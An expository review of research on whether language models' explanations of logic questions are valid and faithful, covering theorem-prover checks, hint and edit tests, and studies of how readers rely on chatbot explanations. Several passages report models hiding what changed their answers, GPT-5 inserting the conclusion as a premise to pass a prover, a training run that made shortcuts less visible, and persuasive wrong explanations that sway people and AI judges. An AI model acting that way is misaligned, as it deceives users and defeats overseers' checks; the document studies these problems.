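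The table also shows that both models answered over 90% of questions correctly without a thinking phase, so most right answers did not depend on it. The models may still have reasoned in their replies, since the basic prompt did not forbid it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of all written reasoning.

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show readers only a summary of their thinking, while the other models in the study show theirs in full. The model writes the explanation in its reply separately, after it has finished thinking. Cohen and colleagues gave their readers explanations from GPT-5, which is a model of this kind.

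Results from two small models in the study show that long reasoning can still be poor. Their developers had trained them to imitate DeepSeek-R1's thinking, and they write it in the same format, but they answered only 56% and 53% of the new test correctly. One question depended on whether playing cards could count as paper currency, which requires that they were made of paper. The smaller model overlooked this gap and instead chose an assumption about when playing cards became available in Massachusetts.

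### A scoring model trained on official explanations

To improve the smaller of these two models, Ku trained it to grade reasoning. LSAC's explanations cover every option, so Ku used them as a marking scheme. Ku took 209 questions from two older tests and scored the reasoning on each out of 10. For each of the five options, the reasoning earned one point for correctly judging the option right or wrong, and a second if its reason matched LSAC's. It earned nothing for an option it did not discuss.

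The Veltrin question has only four options, so its maximum score would be 8, which the per-option justification above would receive. The chain of thought above would score 2 because it discusses only A, although every step in it is valid. The scale thus measures how many options the reasoning covers as well as whether it is valid.

After training on these scores, the model could estimate the score of new reasoning without seeing an official explanation. Ku had the original small model answer each question of the April 2025 test five times and used the scoring model to pick one answer:

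| How the answer was chosen | Logical reasoning | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Most common of five | 50.0% | 55.8% |
| Highest-scoring of five | 62.0% | 63.6% |

Choosing the most common answer did not help with logical reasoning, perhaps because the model tended to repeat the same mistake. On nine questions, the scoring model was right and the majority answer was wrong. On these, the scoring model had picked one or two responses out of five that considered each option more carefully.

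The advantage over the majority is six questions out of 77, for one small model, and Ku calls the experiment a pilot. The result suggests that checking the reasons can help find the right answer, at least where a model is often wrong. It doesn't show that the chosen explanations were good enough for a reader, because Ku measured only whether the final letter was right.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

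In Ku's grading of the 209 training questions, reasoning that ended in the right answer earned 89% of the maximum score on average, compared with 47% for reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. A right answer is therefore good evidence of better reasoning. But part of this difference is automatic, since reasoning that chooses a wrong option will usually lose the points for both that option and the right one.

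Other studies differ widely on how often right answers come with bad reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of right answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8 for soundness. The rate was highest on questions that, unlike LSAT questions, required factual knowledge.

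A count of errors can exaggerate the problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 cases in which a model reached a correct answer but made an error on the way. In eight of them, the error came up while the model was exploring an idea or was later corrected. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two of the 24 cases lacked a valid argument for the answer. A reader who finds a mistake in an explanation should therefore check whether the conclusion depends on it. In the Veltrin question, a wrong remark about why C fails would not affect the argument for A, but reversing the first premise would invalidate it.

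The format of a question affects how often models reach the right answer despite wrong reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) sorted flawed responses by whether the answer, the reasoning or both were wrong. About 96% of the flawed responses that one model, Gemma, gave to a set of true-or-false questions had the right answer but wrong reasoning. Models sometimes guessed correctly first and reasoned afterwards. On multiple-choice questions, a model could make a small calculation error and still choose the right option because it was the closest to the model's result.

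### Arguing for a wrong option on request

A model that can explain the right answer can usually be turned to the defence of a wrong one with a single instruction. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives a model its own explanation and asks it to rewrite the text in support of a different option, keeping the style and structure. For option D of the Veltrin question, the result might be:

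> The argument generalises about how approval works from a single case, the one trial of the drug Veltrin. One case is too little to support that conclusion, so the answer is option D.

The second sentence is true in general, but the argument concludes only that Veltrin is approved, and nothing about how approval works. A reader couldn't tell this from the tone.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested whether explanations written by GPT-5.4 mini swayed other AI models acting as judges. The 180 candidate answers included 96 wrong ones, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote an ordinary explanation and a deliberately persuasive one for them, each specific to the question.

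Models can also attach bad reasons to good answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to answer correctly but give a wrong explanation as if it were right, then checks whether an evaluating model notices. The prompt forbids hints that anything is wrong and tells the model not to refuse, because the task is for research. These instructions suggest that a model might otherwise give the error away or decline. When a model makes a mistake it was not told to make, it gives no such warning, because it presents its reasons in the usual way.

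## Testing whether an explanation is valid and whether it is the model's own reason (2021 to 2026)

Readers can't tell from an explanation's tone whether it contains a mistake, so researchers have looked for tests that don't depend on how it reads. To test validity, they translate the explanation into formal logic and have a program check the inferences. To test faithfulness, they change the question or the reasoning and record whether the model's answer changes. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. Information measures such as REV score how strongly an explanation points to an answer, so they test neither validity nor faithfulness.

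### The Veltrin argument in a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that looks for a proof of a statement from a list of premises, using fixed rules of logic. Before it can check an explanation, someone has to turn the sentences into formulas. Language models now usually do this, and researchers call the step autoformalisation. The Veltrin argument becomes:

- Premise 1: for every x, approved(x) → passed(x)
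- Premise 2: passed(Veltrin)
- Conclusion: approved(Veltrin)

A common way to check an argument is to add the negation of the conclusion to the premises and look for a contradiction. If there is one, the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is valid. The argument here produces no contradiction, as a counterexample shows. In a world where the only drug, Veltrin, has passed a trial but is not approved, Premise 2 is true. Premise 1 is also true, because it concerns only approved drugs and there are none. The conclusion is false, so it does not follow from the premises.

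The same method can check the explanations. According to the sound explanation, for option A, the argument fails because it assumes that passing is enough for approval. The counterexample confirms that the argument fails. If we add the assumption, passed(x) → approved(x), as a third premise, the prover derives the conclusion, which confirms that the assumption would close the gap. The faulty explanation, for option B, derives passed(x) → approved(x) from premise 1, approved(x) → passed(x). The one-drug world is also a counterexample to this inference, so a checker can identify the exact step that fails.

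A prover cannot check everything, and someone still has to judge whether "treats passing as enough" matches the wording of option A. Provers are also a poor fit for strengthen and weaken questions, because a fact can support a conclusion without proving it. Only a counterexample shows that an argument is invalid, because a prover may fail to find a proof of a valid argument if it runs out of time or receives a badly written formula.

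### How many human-written explanations are valid

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, applied this standard to explanations written or assembled by people. They took samples from e-SNLI and from two sets of science questions, WorldTree and QASC. Annotators trained in the field rewrote each explanation as premises and a conclusion, translated it into logic by hand, and sorted it into one of five classes:

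| | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 31.4% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 20.4% |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 31.4% | 26.5% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| Invalid, lacks a plausible premise | 17.6% | 38.8% | 21.6% | 26.0% |
| Invalid, logical error | 9.8% | 6.1% | 17.6% | 11.2% |
| Invalid, no discernible argument | 9.8% | 16.3% | 35.3% | 20.5% |

On average, 57.66% of the explanations were invalid. The logical errors include reversed implications. One QASC question asks which group of animals chordates belong to, and the official answer is vertebrates. The explanation is that chordates have a closed circulatory system and vertebrates have one too. This is the Veltrin argument again, with chordates in place of the drug. (Biologists in fact class vertebrates as a subgroup of chordates, so the official answer is wrong as well.)

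The most common fault, a missing premise, is often harmless. A WorldTree question asks which trait of a bean plant is not affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type, because seed type is inherited and the environment affects acquired characteristics. This follows only if the environment affects nothing but acquired characteristics, and Valentino and colleagues charitably read the explanation that way. They still class it as invalid because it lacks a premise linking changes in the environment to the environment itself. Few readers would notice the gap. The figure of 57.66% therefore shows how often explanations fall short of strict logic, but is weak evidence of how often they mislead. A missing premise matters more in an explanation for an LSAT assumption question, where that premise is the answer.

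The figures are also rough. The paper reports sampling 100 explanations per dataset, but its percentages correspond to samples of 49 to 51. With 50 explanations, a result near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Two annotators chose the same class for 72% of the examples they both classified.

For the two multiple-choice datasets, the annotators also looked for questions with several plausible options where the explanation gave no reason to prefer the official one. These made up 27% of the WorldTree sample and 49% of the QASC sample, so a valid argument for one option can still fail to show why it is better than the others.

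### Repairing an explanation with a prover's feedback

Translating by hand is slow and takes expertise. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, gave the work to language models and used the prover's output to improve the explanations:

1. A language model translates the question, the answer and the explanation into code for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs.
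2. Isabelle reports any syntax errors, and the model corrects them.
3. The model drafts a proof, naming the sentences of the explanation that each step uses.
4. Isabelle checks the proof. If every step holds, the explanation counts as valid.
5. If a step fails, the model receives that step and the sentences behind it, rewrites the explanation and starts again, up to ten times.

In one example, the premise is that a woman is playing the violin, and the claim is that she is playing an instrument. The proof succeeds if the explanation includes the sentence "A violin is an instrument." Without it, the step from "violin" to "instrument" would fail, and the model could use that failure to identify what to add.

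A successor, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, has the model analyse the grammar of each sentence before translating it. It also tests whether the premises contradict one another, since anything at all follows from a contradiction. Both methods used 100 examples from each dataset. The table shows the share of explanations that passed before and after repair:

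| | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| 2024 method, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| 2025 method, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

The starting figures are far below those of Valentino and colleagues, who checked WorldTree explanations by hand and found 39% valid. Much of the difference probably comes from failed translations. When GPT-4 did the translating for the weaker model Llama 2, which still did the rewriting, Llama 2's final score on e-SNLI rose from 7% to 65%.

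The final figures also need careful interpretation because they describe the rewritten explanations, not the originals. The answer was always correct in these experiments, so a good explanation existed. If the answer were wrong, a model could make the proof work by adding a false premise. For example, if asked to repair the argument that Veltrin is approved, it could add that every drug that has passed a safety trial is approved, which the passage doesn't support.

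People who reviewed the 2024 repairs found few false statements. In the QASC sample, 1.82% of GPT-4's repaired explanations contained a false statement. An example is the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is untrue of snakes. They found none in the other two samples. A few repairs, mostly on WorldTree, passed by restating the question and answer.

### Checking reasoning one step at a time

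A checker for LSAT explanations would need to record where each premise comes from. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this for chain-of-thought reasoning. It translates each step and checks whether the step follows from what the reasoning has already established. If not, a language model proposes a supporting premise and labels it as coming from the source text or from common sense. A second check by a language model can reject premises that are absurd or that the text doesn't support. A step fails if it contradicts earlier ones, if no acceptable premise supports it, or if the system cannot translate it.

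The researchers ran it on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet about artificial rule puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last column follows from the others:

| | Reasoning that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers when it passed | Right answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
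| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

On the rule puzzles, which are already close to formal logic, passing the check is a strong sign that the answer is right. It is hardly a sign at all on the biomedical questions, where most of the reasoning failed the check but four fifths of the reasoning that failed still led to the right answer.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, moved the check to the moment of writing. After each step, a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together) checks whether the conclusion follows. The step's score combines this result with a check that its premises are acceptable:

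score = λ × (premises acceptable) + (1 − λ) × (conclusion follows)

Here λ sets the weight of each part. A conclusion counts as 1 if it follows, counts as 0 if the solver refutes it or cannot read it, and gets partial credit if the solver cannot decide. When a step's score is too low, the model rewrites the step.

One of their eight datasets was LogiQA, the Chinese civil service questions, which resemble the LSAT's. Three of the seven models show how varied the results were:

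| | Steps that did not pass, before → after | Right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 54.82% → 31.70% | 50.86% → 55.11% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 63.07% → 68.56% | 62.50% → 65.91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.26% → 16.05% | 61.93% → 54.55% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote far more steps that the solver could verify and got fewer questions right, while Gemini-2.5 wrote fewer verifiable steps and got more questions right. An unverified step may still be valid, because the translation may have failed or the question may have been beyond what the solver could handle. A model may therefore learn to write steps that are easy to formalise rather than to reason well about an informal argument.

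### Errors in the translation

A prover guarantees only that the formulas support the conclusion. If the translator writes premise 1 of the Veltrin argument backwards, as passed(x) → approved(x), the prover will correctly derive that Veltrin is approved and so accept a fallacious argument. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists this reversal among its translation errors. The error is a problem for LSAT questions because a model that misreads a conditional when answering may misread it the same way when translating.

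A wrong translation can also produce the right verdict. If the translator left out premise 1, the prover would still find that the conclusion does not follow. In their survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) warn that a correct verdict therefore does not show that the formulas are correct. They add that a sentence can have several acceptable translations. The formula passed(x) is enough for the Veltrin argument, but it has no separate symbol for the trial. An explanation of why option C is wrong would need a richer formula, because it has to mention the reliability of trials.

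Kim and colleagues tested whether strong models exploit this weakness. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems into the proof language Lean and tried to prove or disprove the conclusions. The researchers told the models to prove a conclusion true in some runs and false in others. A faithful translation of consistent premises allows at most one of these, so success at both means that a translation was unfaithful or the premises were inconsistent. Success at both was uncommon, and many of the cases came from mistakes in the datasets. The models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof using a faithful translation.

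The results changed when the researchers fixed the translation first and asked for the proof separately. GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 cases, and in 59 of the 105 that the researchers analysed, the new premise was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages easily reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem at the start, which comparing the stages can't reveal. In another run, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the language model checking the translations missed the error.

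The 2025 experiment by Quan and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that a high pass rate can hide such errors. They removed the stage that checks quantifiers, the words "every" and "some". With DeepSeek-V3, the share of explanations that passed after repair rose slightly, from 95% to 96% on e-SNLI and from 90% to 93% on QASC. But people who read the formulas found that quantifier errors also rose, by 6 points on e-SNLI and 10 on QASC. The prover could not detect these errors, and some of them may have made proofs easier.

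*SymDiag* (2026) translates each step twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly, and flags the step if the two translations conflict. This should catch careless slips, but it will not catch a misreading that occurs in both translations.

### Planting a hint

Even a perfect translation and a correct proof would not show that the model used the argument to reach its answer. Nobody can read a model's reasons directly, so researchers change something that should affect the answer, or something that should not, and compare the result with the explanation.

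In the hint test, researchers add a clue that is irrelevant to the logic, such as a note before the Veltrin question that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers A without the note and B with it, but explains B only by discussing necessary and sufficient conditions, the explanation omits the note that changed the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used a subtler clue, giving models worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. According to Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, this pattern steered the models towards wrong answers, and their explanations changed to support those answers without mentioning the pattern.

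Reasoning models do better, but they still often omit what changed their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Training can make a model even less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. After that, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

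A failed hint test is strong evidence against an explanation if researchers repeat the question often enough to rule out a random change of answer. A pass is much weaker evidence in its favor, because an explanation that reports the hint's influence may omit others. If the hint doesn't change the answer, the test provides no evidence about the explanation. Planted hints also don't test for a model's existing biases, such as a preference for longer options, because researchers have to know of an influence before they can look for it in the text.

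### Editing the question

Researchers can also edit the question and check whether the model's explanation still accounts for its answer. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model judges whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in" is plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the labels were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throws. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, but the two answers show that the option's position influenced the model, which neither explanation mentioned.

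An edit can also change the logic. The Veltrin passage could become: "Every drug that has passed a safety trial is approved. Veltrin has not passed a safety trial. So Veltrin is not an approved drug." B is now the right answer. A model that originally chose A because it followed the direction of the first premise should switch. If it chooses A again and gives a similar explanation, it may favour options about necessary conditions.

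In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had each of seven models answer a question, rewrite it so that the model's own answer would change to a given target, and then answer the new version. If a model can describe what its answers depend on, the new answer should match the target. The two matched in most cases overall, but on school mathematics problems most models succeeded less than 10% of the time.

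One of those problems concerns the weight of a box of sweets, and the correct answer is 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 was asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it replaced a weight of 2 pounds with 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. The model may not know how it solves such problems, but it could equally have made arithmetic mistakes, first in editing the problem and then in solving it. The success rate on mathematics also rose significantly when the earlier conversation, including the target answer, was still in the context. A model may then repeat the target, so presenting the edited question alone is the fairer test.

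Even when an edit has the predicted effect, the explanation may be unfaithful. A model could switch from A to B on the edited Veltrin question because of the word "not", without following the argument in either version.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

The third test changes the model's reasoning, rather than the question, before the model answers. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose method Agarwal and colleagues also describe, either cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer immediately, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. They then plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original reasoning it was given. If nearly all the answers stay the same even without the reasoning, the model probably did not need it, and the text may justify an answer the model had already settled on.

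On the Veltrin question, a researcher could change "passing is needed for approval" to "passing is enough for approval" in the model's chain of thought. If the model then answers B, the sentence affected its answer. If it still answers A, it either did not use the sentence or detected the error and ignored it.

The cutting test is similarly ambiguous. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut, the model could reach it without writing out the reasoning, but the reasoning may still accurately describe how the model got there. In Ku's experiment, GPT-5 answered more than 90% of LSAT questions correctly with its thinking turned off, so many of its answers would probably stay the same after a cut, including those with sound reasoning. The test also doesn't work on explanations written after the answer, and it requires control over the reasoning, which outsiders don't have for models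 that show only a summary.

### Whether people can see which steps matter

If corrupting a sentence changes the answer, the sentence had some influence. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether 80 people with university degrees could see that influence in the text by noticing which steps build on which.

The researchers used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school mathematics problems. To test whether one sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model rewrite the later one. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, they counted the original as dependent on the deleted sentence. They turned off random sampling so that only the deletion could cause a change, and used a language model to compare the meanings.

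Each participant answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which would change the target if deleted. As a clue, participants also saw how the changed target would begin. The best scorers earned a bonus.

Participants scored 29.0% on average, about two more right answers in 50 than the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did those familiar with reasoning text. Taking longer over a question didn't help. The most popular choice was correct on only 40% of the questions, and it was correct no more often on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed.

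One question shows why the task is hard. In the problem, a runner does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice among the marked sentences was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model wrote something else when that remark was removed. Another marked sentence restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the more obvious source, but without it the model could still get the figure from the problem itself.

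The example also suggests a narrower reading of the result. Deleting a sentence tests what the model would write next, which depends on the flow of the text as well as its logic. A fact that appears twice will seem unimportant, because deleting one copy leaves the other. Participants who looked for logical support may therefore have read the argument correctly and still given the wrong answer. This could explain why participants scored only 20.9% on Qwen-3's reasoning, below chance, compared with 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's. The problems were also much simpler than LSAT questions, and the final answer was never in doubt.

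Still, Levy and colleagues have good evidence for their main conclusion, that people cannot tell how a model used its reasoning by reading it. No participant reached 50% accuracy, even with a real incentive, a clue and only four choices.

### Who needs validity and who needs faithfulness

A test taker who wants to know whether answer A is right needs a valid explanation. If each step holds, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the model chose A by logic, from a hint or by counting words.

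Developers, auditors and people who monitor models for shortcuts need faithful explanations because they have to decide whether to rely on the model for future questions. A valid explanation of an answer that was correct by luck can hide a method that will fail on other questions.

Agarwal and colleagues likewise argue that how much each property matters depends on how the explanation is used. They give the example of a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation of a diagnosis without checking it and chooses the wrong treatment. Unlike a test taker, the doctor may be unable to verify every premise on the spot. Knowing what the model relied on then partly substitutes for checking the argument.

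A faithful explanation can also help a test taker find the mistake behind a wrong answer, as with the explanation for B. But all three faithfulness tests require running the model again under changed conditions, while a reader can check validity just by working carefully through the passage.

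## How readers respond to chatbot explanations, and attempts to make them check (2023 to 2026)

Levy and colleagues asked participants to study a model's reasoning closely, but people who consult a chatbot usually want the answer and may only skim the reasons. Fernandes and colleagues let people use ChatGPT on LSAT questions, then compared how well they did with how well they thought they had done.

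### Higher scores and overestimates

In the first of two studies, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions, each with five options. The screen showed each question beside ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per question, with no upper limit. A button copied the question and its options for pasting into the chat. Participants rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 questions they had answered correctly.

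The second study had 452 participants, 245 with ChatGPT and 207 without. The researchers promised a bonus for accuracy to motivate careful estimates. The first row of the table comes from an earlier study by other researchers, who gave the same questions to 3,543 people without AI.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate of own score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, without AI | 9.45 | |
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 |
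| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 |
| GPT-4o alone, 100 runs | 13.65 | |

People who used ChatGPT scored about three and a half points higher than people without it, but they overestimated their scores by three and a half to four points. Nobody in the first study scored above 16, yet the average participant's estimate of their own score was higher than that. Participants also overestimated ChatGPT, guessing after the task that it would have got 17.7 questions right on its own, about four too many.

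In both studies, people using ChatGPT did slightly but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone, so there was no complementary performance on average. Fernandes and colleagues point out that 55% of participants in the first study and 59% in the second beat the model's average of 13.65. This is weak evidence that those participants improved on the model's answers, because someone who copied every answer from ChatGPT would often get 14 or more right by chance.

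The second study shows that people also overestimate their scores without AI. The overestimate was 3.9 points without ChatGPT and 3.8 with it, because ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount.

Using ChatGPT also did not help people recognise which of their answers were wrong. Readers who check an explanation should feel less sure of an answer when the reasoning is bad. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with ChatGPT had an average confidence of 86 in their right answers and 83 in their wrong ones, compared with 78 and 73 for people without it. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated how often a person's confidence would be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without, where guessing would give 50%.

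Many participants in the first study seem to have done little checking. 59% said they relied heavily on the chatbot, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer, while 22% said they used it to check answers they had already worked out. About three quarters of the 11,944 messages were copies or near-copies of the questions. People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies.

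These experiments test a chatbot as a whole. ChatGPT normally explains its answers, but participants could ask it for anything, and no group received answers without reasons. The gain in accuracy could therefore come entirely from the answers. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues compared answers with and without reasons on LSAT questions.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer, though on factual questions. Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered correctly half the time. Depending on the question, its answer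 came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations, asking it to justify the wrong answer when Theta was meant to be wrong.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) | Average |
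|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 72.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 80.5% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 70.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 78.4% |

The difference measures discernment, or how much more readily people accept right answers than wrong ones, while the average measures how much they rely on the model overall. Something that only makes people more willing to agree raises the average but leaves the difference roughly unchanged. The difference starts below zero here because the questions were deceptive and the wrong answer usually looked more likely.

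Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues conclude only that reliance increased in both cases. People were also less likely to ask a follow-up question when given an explanation. The likelihood was 28% whether the answer was right or wrong, compared with 71% for right answers and 65% for wrong ones given without an explanation or sources.

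Some readers noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. According to the explanation for the Brazil question, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such a contradiction. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the answers that came with one, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. However, people may have found the three questions with contradictions easier for other reasons.

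Sources improved discernment by 16 points and hardly changed overall reliance. Yet participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open links, which could explain some of this difference.

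An LSAT question has no outside source to check against, because the passage is already on the screen. The nearest equivalent is to link each claim in the explanation to the passage sentence it relies on. Nguyen and colleagues did this with matching colours, and their readers caught fewer wrong solutions.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invite a quick but wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

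*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern shows that the AI influenced them, but it doesn't alone show that they failed to think. Someone who reads a bad argument carefully and believes it reaches the same wrong answer as someone who never reads it. The two need different remedies, because the first has to learn to recognise bad arguments and the second has to start reading them. If people do read the reasons, bad logic should persuade them less than good logic.

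### Whether readers notice bad logic

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI explanations change people's beliefs about news headlines. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the label, and another also saw an explanation by GPT-3. The researchers got arguments for both sides by having GPT-3 complete the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because".

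An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it includes about 600 people who judged trivia instead of headlines. The final paper reports results only for headlines. The earlier version also gets one trivia example wrong. It lists the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

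A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than wrong labels alone did.

Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction. If someone rates a false headline 2, an honest explanation can lower the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to three. The researchers measured the size of the change regardless of direction, so if most people's initial ratings leaned the right way, deceptive explanations would produce larger changes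 even if they were no more convincing. The researchers did not preregister this comparison between deceptive and honest explanations.

The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct, and as invalid otherwise. One headline reported that the broadcaster Newsmax planned to expand to capitalise on support for Donald Trump. The explanation for labelling it true was that Newsmax had supported Trump and hired his former campaign manager. This explanation is invalid because both claims could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand.

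When a deceptive explanation argued that a false headline was true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues take this as a sign that some readers noticed that the conclusion didn't follow, and recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments.

The results for true headlines do not support this reading. Deceptive explanations of true headlines argue that the headline is false, so readers who reject them should keep believing the headline. Belief should then be higher after invalid explanations than after valid ones. It was instead an estimated 0.31 points lower, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The experiment also had only 28 deceptive explanations, about seven for each combination of headline truth and explanation validity, so something else about a few of them could have produced the effect.

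People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were no better than others at resisting deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading such an explanation.

Someone judging a headline may not know whether the facts in the explanation are true, so the logic may be all they can check. On an LSAT question, the reader can check everything, but the errors are harder to see. The Newsmax explanation has an obvious gap, whereas the explanation for option B of the Veltrin question reverses a conditional in the middle of a fluent sentence.

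### Turning the explanation into a question

If readers tend to accept reasons without checking them, a system could ask them for the conclusion instead of giving it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 participants judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. They compared giving no feedback, an explanation from an AI that was always right, and the relevant information phrased as a question.

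For the Veltrin argument, an explanation might read:

> The argument is invalid because passing a safety trial does not guarantee approval.

The corresponding question would be:

> If a drug has passed a safety trial, does it follow that the drug is approved?

A reader can accept the explanation without thinking about trials, but to answer the question, they have to reread the first premise and check which part implies the other.

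Participants who received questions recognised logically flawed statements significantly more accurately than those who received explanations or no feedback. This is surprising because the AI was always right, so anyone who accepted all its explanations would have made no mistakes. Some participants must have ignored or rejected correct explanations.

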